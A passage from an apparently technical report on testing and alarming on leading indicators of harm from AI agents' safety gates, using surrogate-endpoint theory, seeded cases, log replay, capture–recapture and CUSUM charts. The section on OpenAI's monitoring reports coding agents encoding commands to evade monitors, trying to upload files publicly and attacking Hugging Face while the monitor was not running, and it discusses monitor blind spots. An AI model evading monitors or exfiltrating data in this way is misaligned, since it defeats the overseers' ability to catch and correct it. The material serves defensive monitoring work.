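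Some harms have no margin to measure. A private message sent to the wrong person is disclosed as soon as they read it, and there may be no increasingly close calls beforehand. An attacker may also go straight to the most damaging action. Cavadas and colleagues note that the method assumes the underlying process is smooth enough to extrapolate beyond the observed data, and there is little reason to expect that for such harms.

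Collecting enough data is another obstacle. At 45 near misses a week, the operator in the example would need more than four weeks to collect 200, even if it found all of them and every one had a measurable margin. The small operator, with a hundredth of the traffic, would need more than eight years. A junction may keep the same layout for that long, but an AI system's model, tools and users would have changed many times.

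## Testing an indicator against real harm in one's own deployment

Near misses predicted deaths across thousands of mines, but only weakly, and the same relationship may not hold for a particular AI system. An operator therefore has to test an indicator on its own deployment before relying on it. The indicator must change before harm does. It must predict harm better than exposure alone, because a busier week produces both more near misses and more harm. It must also keep predicting harm after the operator changes the system, since a new model, tool or threshold often makes the harm estimates worse. Medical researchers have studied this last requirement for decades, because a treatment can stop an early measurement from predicting the outcome that matters.

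### What medicine asks of a surrogate endpoint

A drug trial that waits for deaths can take years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call this measure a surrogate endpoint, and the outcome it stands in for the target outcome. An operator who tracks near misses instead of harm is also using a surrogate, but to evaluate a new release or threshold rather than a drug.

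In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. He wrote them for rates over time, but a simpler version uses probabilities, with S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment:

- P(harm | S, Z) = P(harm | S). For anyone who knows the surrogate, the treatment adds no information about the risk.
- P(harm | S) ≠ P(harm). The surrogate predicts the outcome.
- If the treatment changes the surrogate, it also changes the average risk of the outcome.

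*Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, explains that Prentice wanted a test for an effect on the surrogate to also be a valid test for an effect on the outcome.

For an AI system, Z could be the release, old or new, and S the near-miss share. The first criterion then requires a share of 4.5% to mean the same risk of harm under both releases. A release that weakens the later safeguards violates this criterion. In the earlier example, weaker safeguards lowered the near-miss share to 2.6% while harms rose from 5 to 25 a week.

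The intervention rate also fails the first criterion. A looser threshold and a better estimator can both reduce interventions by 10%, but only the looser threshold raises the risk.

Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, call Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that the first criterion requires two risks to be exactly equal, while data can only show that the difference is probably below some limit, and that limit is high when few harms have been recorded.

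### Pooling many trials

A later approach combines many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the target outcome, and distinguishes two kinds of association between the two. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* ranks both kinds above a plausible mechanism as evidence. The last column of the table gives the equivalent of each level of evidence for an AI operator.

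| Evidence | In medicine | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible mechanism | The surrogate lies on the path from disease to outcome | Near misses and harms both begin with a wrongly allowed action |
| Individual-level association | Patients with a worse surrogate have worse outcomes | Weeks or customers with more near misses have more harm |
| Trial-level association | Treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more | Releases that reduce near misses more also reduce harm more |

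Trial-level evidence matters most and is the hardest to get. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, surrogates usually pass at the level of individual patients but less often at the level of trials. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer trials in which the correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and on survival was 0.7 or less for 52% of surrogates and 0.85 or more for only 23%. The mining studies offer only individual-level evidence, because they didn't test whether a change that reduces near misses also reduces deaths.

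Even strong trial-level evidence applies only to the treatments in the trials. An analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants found that the more a drug lowered blood pressure, the more it reduced heart disease and strokes. Manyara and colleagues say researchers still need separate evidence for renal denervation, a procedure that lowers blood pressure by disabling nerves near the kidneys. Similarly, an operator who has validated an indicator on twenty threshold changes has little evidence about how it will behave after a change of model.

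Pooled trials also show how much a surrogate must change before it implies a change in the outcome. Medical statisticians call this the surrogate threshold effect. Suppose that across an operator's past releases, the logarithm of the change in harm averages 0.8 times the logarithm of the change in near misses, and single releases scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 0.4. A rise in near misses then implies a rise in harm, with 95% confidence, only if

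0.8 × ln(ratio of near misses) > 1.96 × 0.4,

which means that near misses must grow to about 2.7 times their old level. The operator couldn't conclude from a mere doubling that harm had risen. The calculation treats the 0.8 as exact, so the real threshold would be higher.

### When the surrogate improves and the outcome gets worse

In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. It seemed sensible to give these patients drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this idea on patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

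The drugs reduced extra heartbeats, the surrogate measure, but more than doubled the death rate. Extra heartbeats predicted death among untreated patients, but a patient taking the drug had a different risk from an untreated patient with equally few extra heartbeats. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors then made a similar mistake in the other direction when they applied the trial's result to kinds of heart disease that it had not studied.

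A release can do the same to near misses. In the earlier example, nearly all of the 44 file deletions were reversed from backups, but most of the six messages disclosing private data caused harm. If a new release halves the dangerous deletions but doubles the dangerous messages, near misses fall from 45 to about 26 a week, while harms rise from 5 to between 8 and 9.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate helps the outcome on average, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) shows that neither a strong correlation nor knowing the direction of the surrogate's causal effect can rule it out. Researchers have since derived several sets of conditions that do rule it out, and *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization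 of Surrogate Markers* (2026) summarises them. In this example, separate counts for each type of harm would have revealed the doubling of messages.

### Releases as trials

Large software companies have the closest equivalent to a set of pooled trials. They give a new feature to a random group of users, measure something early, and occasionally wait long enough to measure the result they care about. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) describes how to use a log of such tests to choose an early measure for later tests. An AI operator could build a similar log by giving each new release to a random half of its users for the first few weeks.

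*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most thought that a change's early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. Exceptions occur, particularly when a change affects the quality of content. For example, when Facebook stopped demoting clickbait for a random group of users, their activity was higher after one month but lower after two years.

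The experts also agreed that a proxy works well only within one class of change. A proxy learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to a ranking algorithm. A proxy can also stop predicting the outcome once teams try to improve it. If people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without keeping more users. A team that has to reduce near misses could similarly make the agent's dangerous actions harder for reviewers to recognise.

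A proxy that usually agrees with the outcome can still miss many of the cases it is meant to detect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, compared 14-day predictions with 63-day results for 1,098 variants in 200 tests at Netflix. The two led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time. But the predictions identified only 65% of the variants that were significant improvements, and 79% of the improvements they predicted were real. For all three figures to hold, no more than about one variant in ten can have been a significant improvement, so most of the agreement came from variants with no clear effect. Similarly, an indicator of failing harm estimates would agree with the outcome in nearly every week without a degradation, even if it missed a third of the degradations.

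Netflix also had an easier task because its proxy was an early measurement of the outcome itself, whereas a near miss is a different event from a harm.

Two further problems affect any operator who compares releases:

- **Shared noise.** If one group of users happens to include somebody whose agent attempts many dangerous actions, that group will have more near misses and more harms. The two measures then appear to move together even if the release affects neither. Sigerson and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to split each group at random, measure the proxy in one part and the outcome in the other.
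- **Missing failures.** Companies stop obviously bad experiments early, so they have less long-term data on bad changes than on good ones. An operator who rolls back a dangerous release within a day is right to do so, but will have few harms from which to learn what its indicators do before a disaster.

### A procedure for validation

An operator can apply these lessons in four steps.

1. **Fix the definitions.** Before looking at the results, the operator writes down what counts as harm, how the indicator is calculated and how far ahead it should predict. For example, the harm might be data that a customer can't restore within a day, and the indicator might have to predict such harm over the next four weeks. An operator who tries five indicators at six time lags makes 30 comparisons. If they were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be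 79%.
2. **Fit on an early period.** The operator fits two models to the same weeks. One predicts harm from the number of actions alone, and the other adds the indicator:

 ln(expected harms in the next four weeks) = ln(actions in those weeks) + a + b × indicator this week.

The exposure-only model sets b to zero. The operator keeps a, b and the alarm level unchanged and compares the two models' predictions on data from a later period, which starts at least four weeks after the first one ends so that no harm counts in both. The later period should include at least one new model, tool or threshold, and the operator should report the results before and after each change. The operator should also report the lead time, the share of degradations that the indicator missed, and the number of false alarms per year.

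The first harm after a degradation may occur early by luck, so an indicator's lead time is better measured against an alarm that uses only harm counts and has the same false-alarm rate. Suppose the small operator's harm-count alarm goes off at two harms within any five weeks. After recall falls to 80%, it takes about 13 weeks on average to go off. If the near-miss alarm goes off after four weeks, its lead time is about nine weeks.

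As with the clinical risk models, a successful warning can look like a false alarm, so the operator should judge each alarm by a follow-up audit of the gate's recall as well as by later harm. The operator also has to define degradation in advance, for instance as true recall below 90%. Otherwise, it could later explain away every degradation that the indicator missed.

Average results can hide groups for which an indicator doesn't work. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for auditing proxies, looks for such groups among users. For an AI gate, it is natural to group cases by type of harm, tool and customer.

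### How little a few harms can show

Most operators have too few harms to complete this procedure. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals for the expected number of harms, assuming that harms occur independently.

| Harms counted | 95% confidence interval | Time for the large operator, healthy gate | Time for the small operator, healthy gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | Less than two days | 20 weeks |
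| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 1 week | Almost 2 years |
| 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 | 4 weeks | Almost 8 years |

After two years and five harms, the small operator's true harm rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the observed rate to more than twice that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the harm rate between two equally long periods, an operator needs about 24 harms in the first period and 49 in the second. The large operator would record its first 24 harms in five weeks, while the small one would take more than nine years.

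The number of degradations limits the test even more than the number of harms, because a hundred harms from one failed release still count as one degradation. If an indicator gave a warning before all three of an operator's past degradations, the 95% confidence interval for the share it detects would run from 29% to 100%. If it gave a warning before ten out of ten, the lower end would rise only to 69%.

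Randomising releases doesn't remove this limit. If the large operator gives a release to half its users for four weeks, each half will have about 10 harms. A release with no effect on harm could easily appear to double or halve it. The operator would need many releases to detect a pattern despite this noise, and Sigerson and colleagues say few platforms have enough long experiments to learn a proxy from.

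Operators that have seen almost no harm can instead run three tests that use known harmful cases, past logs and a second detector. These tests can show whether an indicator responds when the gate gets worse, but not whether it predicts actual losses.

### Seeding known harmful cases

An operator can send actions it already knows are harmful through the estimator and gate, mixed with ordinary traffic, and count how many the gate blocks. It must stop any that pass the gate from running, and exclude all the test actions from its other indicators. If the estimator returns no answer and the gate lets the action through, that counts as a miss.

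With 300 independent cases a week and a recall of 95%, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 300) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

If recall falls to 80%, the margin grows to 4.5 points, so the operator would notice the change within a week. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. *Silent Blindness* (2026), a study of faults in malware detectors, gives 7.8 × p(1 − p) / ε² as the approximate number of labelled cases needed to detect a change of ε in a rate p. Detecting a fall of one percentage point from 95% would take about 3,700 cases, or 12 weeks of seeding.

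Variants of the same case provide less information than independent cases. Suppose an operator writes 30 dangerous scenarios and makes ten variants of each, and the gate's verdicts on variants of one scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 cases then provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 2.5 to 5.8 points. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole families of related cases to calculate confidence intervals. Its main test had 25,484 labels but only 44 families.

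Airports have used a similar method for years. Their software projects images of guns or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that some of these images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. The test may also change the performance it measures. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines whether planted targets make people better at finding real ones. Seeded cases won't make a harm estimator more alert, but it can learn them if the operator trains it on them.

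Artificial cases are often easier to detect than real ones. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports one detector's recall separately for each attack origin.

| Origin of the malicious text | Recall |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.2% |
| Transformed from an original | 97.0% |
| Synthetic | 99.9% |

The overall recall of 94.8% mostly reflects the test's mix of synthetic and original attacks. An operator who seeded only synthetic attacks would conclude that the detector missed one in a thousand, but it missed about one in seven of the original attacks.

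The problem is worst when the same people write the detector and the test. In *NovaFabric* (2026), a tool that removes passwords and keys from agents' logs found all 14 planted credentials, but the developers had designed the credentials to match the tool's rules. They acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the rules cover what a real agent would encounter. Even if the credentials had been representative, finding all 14 would be compatible with a true recall of 77%.

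Seeded cases are therefore better for detecting a change in recall than for measuring its level. The operator should draw some of them from its own near misses and incidents, and withhold some from the team that tunes the estimator. When it replaces old cases, it should run the old and new sets together for a few weeks so that it can tell whether a rise in recall comes from easier cases or a better gate.

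Operators can also use weekly seeding to test other indicators. If recall on seeded cases falls by ten points and the drift measure doesn't change, the drift measure has failed to detect the decline, even if no one was harmed.

### Replaying logs with a weakened estimator

An operator can test its indicators before its estimator fails by deliberately damaging a copy of the estimator, running the copy on last month's logged actions and recalculating every indicator. *Silent Blindness* used this design for malware detectors. It introduced faults into each detector and compared its recall and false alarms with those of the undamaged version on the same 7,400 test cases.

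The damage should imitate the ways in which harm estimators fail. The table shows what an operator could expect in the example week.

| Damage | Interventions | Distribution of scores | Near-miss share from audits | Recall on seeded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every score | Fall | Shifts clearly | Rises | Falls |
| Add random noise to the scores | Usually rise, because there are so many harmless actions to push over the threshold | Spreads out | Rises | Falls |
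| Give ordinary low scores to 150 harmful actions of one type | Fall from 10,000 to 9,850 | Hardly changes | Rises from 4.5% to 18.4%, if the audits find the low-scoring misses | Falls only if the seeds include that type |

The operator should try several kinds of damage because, as the last row shows, a drift monitor that immediately detects halved scores can completely miss a blind spot.

Because both versions process the same actions, ordinary variation in traffic cancels out, and the replay reveals very small effects. A live monitor doesn't have this advantage. *Silent Blindness* measures changes of about 0.1 percentage points, but calculates that a monitor in the field would need more than 70,000 labelled observations to detect one. The operator should therefore compare each effect with the indicator's normal variation. In the last row, for instance, the fall of 150 interventions is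 only about half the weekly standard deviation in the earlier retry-chain example.

To estimate lead time and missed degradations, the operator can start the damage at different dates in a long log and record when each indicator's alarm goes off. Any alarms that go off when the undamaged estimator runs on the same log are false alarms. Fifty starting dates in one month of traffic aren't fifty independent tests, because they reuse the same users and tasks.

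The replay also needs labels for actions that the original gate blocked but the damaged one would allow. Reviewers can judge whether these actions were harmful, but nobody can observe what they would have led to, so the operator has to assume how many would have been near misses. The test also covers only the kinds of failure that someone thought to simulate.

### Comparing two independent detectors

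Ecologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching and marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. This method, capture–recapture, can also estimate the number of defects from the findings of two inspectors. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the data it requires: the number of defects found only by one inspector, only by the other, and by both.

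If detector A finds n₁ harmful actions, detector B finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

The reasoning is that if B finds 40% of what A found, and the two are independent, B probably finds about 40% of everything.

Suppose detector A is a language model that reads the actions the gate allowed, and detector B checks the storage and email systems for damage or leaks. In the example week, A finds 30 of the 50 wrongly allowed actions, B finds 20, and 12 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50, with a margin of error of about 14. The operator has found 38 harmful actions and can infer that both detectors missed about 12 more. After the gate's recall falls to 80%, the same detectors would find about 120 and 80, with 48 in common, for an estimate of 200.

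The estimate is too low if both detectors tend to miss the same cases. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested two programs that detect AI-written text on two collections of such text, and found correlations of 0.27 and 0.18 between their misses. With correlations of that size, detectors A and B would find more of the same cases, and the estimate would average about 39 or 42 instead of 50.

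Detectors from the same developer can overlap much more in what they miss. In the same study, one product missed 36% of the texts that its developer's other model missed, but only 4% of those the other model detected. The researchers decided not to count the two as independent evidence.

The error is even larger when both detectors miss an entire type of harm. If the gate starts to allow 150 harmful actions of an unfamiliar type and neither detector catches them, the counts remain 30, 20 and 12, and the estimate stays at 50 when the true number is 200. The result should therefore be treated as a lower limit unless the operator has good grounds to think that the detectors fail for different reasons.

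False positives make the estimate too high. If A also flags 30 harmless actions and B another 20, the calculation becomes 60 × 40 / 12 = 200, and the gate appears to have degraded. Reviewers have to confirm every flagged action before the operator uses the formula. The estimate is also too high if each detector tends to find what the other misses.

The small operator has only one wrongly allowed action every two weeks. In most weeks, the detectors would find no actions in common, so the formula would divide by zero. Even over a full year, there would be only about 26 such actions, and the estimate would be 26, give or take 10.

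### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. A language model (GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time) reads each agent's full record, including its reasoning and tool calls, and sends more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes. Across tens of millions of records, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. It also flagged every case that employees reported on their own, and others that nobody reported.

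Some alerts were for agents that encoded commands to get around monitors or tried to upload files to the public internet, so the monitor does find real misbehaviour. But the rate of one alert in tens of thousands of records doesn't measure how often agents misbehave without being noticed.

The employee reports are the only evidence about missed cases. They allow a capture–recapture comparison, with the monitor as detector A and the employees as detector B. A's list included every case B found, so m = n₂ and the formula gives N = n₁, which would mean the monitor missed nothing.

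One objection is that employee reports are a weak test because employees report only what they happen to notice, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files or openly ignores an instruction. A monitor that reads the whole record should find these cases easy too, so the two are unlikely to be independent. Subtle misbehaviour could escape both, and no number of employee reports would reveal it. The number of reports also matters. If the monitor catches all ten reported cases, that is compatible with it catching 69% of such cases in general. If it catches all fifty out of fifty, the figure is 93%.

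A stronger test would plant attacks designed to evade the monitor. One reasonable objection is that an agent would first have to plan such an attack, and the monitor could detect the plan by reading the agent's reasoning. That holds only if the reasoning remains informative and the monitor is running. The monitor was not running on the evaluation from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face four months later.

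OpenAI uses its own most capable model as the monitor, which creates a further risk because the monitor may come from the same family as the agent and share its blind spots. Adding monitors from other developers would help, as would randomly auditing records that triggered no alert. If reviewers found no misbehaviour in 3,000 such records, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate at about one in 1,000. Across 20 million records, that would still allow about 20,000 missed cases.

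### Public incident databases as a harm record

An operator with few harms of its own might try to validate its indicators on harms caused by other people's systems. The AI Incident Database collects such cases, mostly from news reports, and contained 1,200 incidents in October 2025. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well the database tracks events in automated driving, the one field with a good independent record. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report every collision within ten days, and to report the miles they drive.

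The researchers sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", first from the database and then from the mandatory reports. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, while chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

Monthly counts of incidents and collisions had a correlation of only 0.12. Allowing for late news reports raised it to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

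Part of the disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no incident in 46 of the 85 months. The researchers put those months in the phase "no evidenced occurrence", which never appeared in the mandatory record. But in the other 39 months, the database and the mandatory record showed the same phase only 13 times, and about eight matches would be expected by chance. The exact figures may be wrong, because the paper dates the 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, a span of only 74 months.

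Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can still learn from the database by reading the reports. From the reports, they identified the main changes in California, including the start of Cruise's service in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. But they already knew the industry's history, so this was not a blind test. The changes were also in how many vehicles were on the road, not in how dangerous each vehicle was.

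The database can't separate the two because it has no measure of exposure. The number of incidents was flat, but when the researchers divided it by miles driven, the rate fell, although the fall was small enough to be due to chance. For most AI systems, nobody outside the company knows how many actions the system takes. An operator can use public incidents as scenarios for seeding, but a rise or fall in their number is almost no evidence of whether the operator's own indicators work.

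## Setting alarms and deciding what to do when they fire

An operator that has tested its indicators still has to decide which values call for action and what the action should be. Setting these limits and responses in advance is safer, because if the operator waits until an indicator looks bad, people who want to keep the service running will decide what counts as bad.

### Limits tied to claims

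UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, offers a way to choose thresholds. It is built around a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines a safety performance indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the developer has to correct the argument or the system. A measurement that lacks a threshold or a linked claim can still be useful for managing the product, but it is not a safety performance indicator.

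Suppose the operator in the example week argues that its system will cause at most 30 harms a week. The argument depends on three claims.

| Claim | Indicator | Original week | After recall falls to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1,500 harmful proposals a week | Confirmed blocks plus misses, from audits | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The gate misses at most 10% of them | Miss rate, from audits and seeded cases | 5% | 20% |
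| At most 20% of the misses cause harm | Harms ÷ (harms + near misses) | 10% | 10% |

If all three claims hold, the system causes at most 1,500 × 10% × 20% = 30 harms a week. After recall falls, it causes 20 a week, which is still within the limit. But the second claim is now false, so the argument no longer supports the limit. If the other two figures rose to their permitted maximums, the system would cause 60 harms a week.

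Koopman (2020), in *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics*, gives a similar example. A car has two computers, and the safety case assumes that each fails once a year. If one actually fails every ten minutes, the passengers may notice nothing all day because the other takes over, but both will fail at the same time much sooner than the developer calculated. He also recommends measuring how often the system uses a fallback and how often the fallback works. A fallback that works 90% of the time instead of the assumed 99% fails ten times as often.

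A crossed threshold disproves the claim about the indicator, but it doesn't show that harm has increased. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for the UK Department for Transport, Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that nobody has established how well leading indicators predict harm from automated vehicles. They propose checking what kinds of events cross each indicator's threshold. If 10% are collisions and 60% are near collisions, they count the indicator as seven times as useful as recording collisions alone. This treats a near collision as equal to a collision, which the evidence from mines and roads doesn't support.

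Chance can also push a measurement over its threshold. Koopman and Kane consider a fleet that is allowed one incident per 100 million kilometres. An incident on one vehicle may be the one allowed, so the developer has to look at the whole fleet's history. The small operator has the same difficulty with near misses. One or two in a week are unremarkable, so it needs a way to tell when several ordinary-looking weeks add up to a problem.

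### A chart for rare counts

With a hundredth of the example traffic, the small operator expects 0.45 near misses a week from a healthy gate and 1.8 after recall falls to 80%. A CUSUM chart, the kind of running total that the clinical researchers adapted for risk models, also works for counts like these. Each week, the operator calculates

total = max(0, last week's total + near misses − k)

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit h. Because the total never falls below zero, a long quiet period can't offset a later run of bad weeks.

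The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a formula for k, based on the acceptable rate μₐ and the rate the operator wants to detect, μ_d:

k = (μ_d − μₐ) / ln(μ_d / μₐ) = (1.8 − 0.45) / ln 4 = 0.97.

A weekly count of exactly k would be equally likely under both rates. A count above k is evidence that the gate has degraded, and a count below k is evidence that it is healthy. The chapter recommends rounding k to a whole number, which is 1 here, so that anyone can update the chart by hand.

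The table shows ten invented weeks, with recall falling at the start of week 6.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In week 4, two near misses raise the total to 1, and the quiet week that follows brings it back to 0. After recall falls, the weeks with two or three near misses add more to the total than the other weeks subtract. With a limit of 3, the alarm goes off in week 9, the fourth week of the degradation. A rule that required four near misses in a single week would not have triggered an alarm.

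The chapter reports a case from a Motorola sensor factory, where staff pulled wires until they broke and counted one type of break in each sample of 16 units. The CUSUM chart detected a rise in these breaks at the tenth sample, while a standard chart, which treated each sample separately, detected it at the fourteenth.

The chart assumes near misses occur independently, so the operator should enter the number of separate causes and immediately investigate any cause that recurs many times.

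#### Choosing the alarm limit

A higher limit produces fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The last column of the table assumes that recall falls to 80% once every two years on average.

| Limit | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after recall falls | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62 weeks | 2.9 weeks | 37% |
| 3 | 270 weeks (5 years) | 4.1 weeks | 72% |
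| 4 | 1,150 weeks (22 years) | 5.4 weeks | 92% |

These delays are for a total that was at zero when recall fell. For comparison, the rule requiring four near misses in one week gives a false alarm every 16 years and takes about nine weeks to detect the fall. A CUSUM with a limit of 4 gives fewer false alarms and detects the fall sooner.

The best limit depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a harm. The degraded gate causes 0.15 more harms a week than the healthy one. Raising the limit from 3 to 4 delays detection by about 1.2 weeks, which adds about 0.19 harms per degradation, but it also prevents about 0.29 false alarms over the same two years. The higher limit is worthwhile only if a false alarm is more than about 0.6 times as bad as a harm. By the same calculation, a limit of 2 is best if a false alarm is less than about 0.14 times as bad as a harm. An operator who first responds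 to an alarm with a few extra hours of auditing may well choose 2, while one who shuts down the service will want a higher limit.

Software can calculate these averages for other rates. Knoth's *pois.cusum.arl* describes a function in the programming language R that calculates the average time a chart takes to reach its limit. R Documentation's *pois.cusum.crit.L0L1* includes a design for counts close to the small operator's. The design is meant to detect a rise from 0.52 to 1.58 events per period within about seven periods, with one false alarm every 500 periods.

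The rates must include only the near misses that the operator finds. If it finds only one in five, it expects 0.45 near misses every five weeks instead of every week, so it could update the same chart every five weeks. With a limit of 2, detection then takes 15 weeks on average, slightly longer than the 13 weeks it takes to see two harms close together.

#### When the expected count changes

If traffic doubles, a healthy gate produces 0.9 near misses a week. An operator that still subtracts 1 each week, with a limit of 3, will get a false alarm about every 20 weeks instead of every 270. The operator should therefore also double k, the amount it subtracts each week.

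*Approaches to Syndromic Surveillance When Data Consist of Small Regional Counts* deals with the same problem in disease monitoring. Rogerson and Yamada charted clinic visits for lower respiratory infections in 287 areas around Boston, many with only about one case every nine days. Visits vary with the season and fall at weekends, so they used three years of data to predict each area's daily count and adjusted the chart to those predictions. They caution that if the predictions are poor, alarms reflect errors in the prediction model more than any change in health.

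The opposite mistake is to update the expected count from recent near misses. If the gate gets worse gradually, the expected count rises along with the actual one, and the deterioration looks normal on the chart. The operator should adjust the expected count for traffic but keep the near-miss rate from a period when it knew the gate was working properly.

### The cost of many indicators

Suppose an operator watches 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in any week. The chance of at least one false alarm is

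1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

On average, the operator gets one false alarm every week.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of indicators. To keep the combined chance at 5%, each of the 20 indicators gets 0.25%. This slows detection, especially of small changes. If a degradation moves an indicator by 1.5 times its normal weekly standard deviation, a 5% limit detects it in 44% of weeks, or after about two weeks on average. A 0.25% limit detects it in less than 10% of weeks, so the average wait is more than ten weeks.

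Rogerson and Yamada applied this correction to their 287 charts. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all the charts at 5% over 303 days, they had to limit each chart to an average of one false alarm every 1.7 million days. Even so, 58 charts went off. Visits across the region had risen by more than 10%, so many of these alarms probably had a common cause. An AI operator with a chart for each customer should check the total across all customers before investigating them one by one.

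The correction is too strict if indicators overlap, because their false alarms then tend to occur together. When Rogerson and Yamada combined each area with its neighbours, simulations showed they could correct for about 160 charts instead of 287. An operator can make a similar estimate by running all its indicators on past logs from a healthy period and counting the weeks with at least one alarm. The betting tests described earlier remain valid no matter how often the operator checks them, but if it runs several, it still has to divide the permitted error among them.

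The operator could also act only when at least three of the 20 indicators go off in the same week, which lowers the chance of a false alarm from 64% to about 7.5%. But an unfamiliar type of harm may affect only the near-miss share, and this rule would then miss it.

Some systems combine their measures into a single score. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a monitor for AI agents that corrects for several drift measures and also summarises an agent's condition as a number from −1 to 1. A single number is easy to watch, but opposite changes in the underlying measures can cancel out. If fewer interventions raise the score, a gate that starts letting harmful actions through will push it up by blocking less.

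It is usually better to set alarms on a few indicators tied to claims and use the rest to find the cause of an alarm, because false alarms add up. Three independent charts that each give a false alarm every 270 weeks on average will together give one every 90 weeks. The operator can still record dozens of other measures, but nobody has to respond to an unusual weekly value in one of them.

### Finding the cause

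Once an alarm goes off, the near-miss share, the intervention rate and drift can together narrow down the cause. In the table, drift means a change in the logged inputs or in their scores under the current estimator.

| Near-miss share | Interventions | Drift | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | None | A tool now has a different effect, or the estimator misses a new type of harm | Group the misses by tool and type of harm, and compare tool versions |
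| Up | Down | Scores lower | The estimates have slipped, or users have found wording that scores lower | Rerun the estimator on stored actions |
| Up | Down | None | Someone loosened the threshold | Apply the old threshold to the new scores |
| Up | Up | Inputs changed | New traffic that the estimator handles badly | Measure recall separately for the new traffic |
| Flat | Up | Scores higher | More harmful requests, or harmless ones that look dangerous | Audit the blocked actions |
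| Flat | Flat | Inputs changed | Probably harmless drift | Audit a sample of the new inputs |
| Down | Up | None | Someone tightened the threshold | Find out how much harmless work the gate now blocks |
| Down | Flat | None | Later safeguards have weakened, or reviewers find fewer near misses | Count harms, and add known cases to the review queue |

"Flat" means within normal variation, so it includes the slight fall in interventions that a drop in recall can cause.

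Before using the table, the operator should rule out a change in its own measurements, such as extra reviewers or a new definition of a near miss. Having reviewers relabel a set of old cases takes a few hours and can save weeks of searching for a fault in the estimator.

The fifth row may need an urgent response even though the gate is working normally. If harmful requests double, harms double too, and the operator may need to block an attacker's account rather than repair the estimator. In the last row, the near-miss share can fall because more of the gate's misses cause harm, so the drop is easy to mistake for good news.

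Several causes can also occur together. A new model may change both the traffic and the pattern of scores on the same day. Releasing changes to the agent, the estimator and the threshold separately gives the operator a better chance of telling their effects apart.

### Graded responses

Pan and colleagues recommend that the response to a detected risk grow with its severity, from extra logging to pausing execution, asking a person to confirm, blocking the action or isolating the system. These are responses to an agent's actions, but an operator whose harm estimator may be failing has a similar range of options.

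| Response | Most useful when | Main cost | Effect on the indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger audit sample | The cause is unclear | Reviewers' time | Raw near-miss counts rise because reviewers find more |
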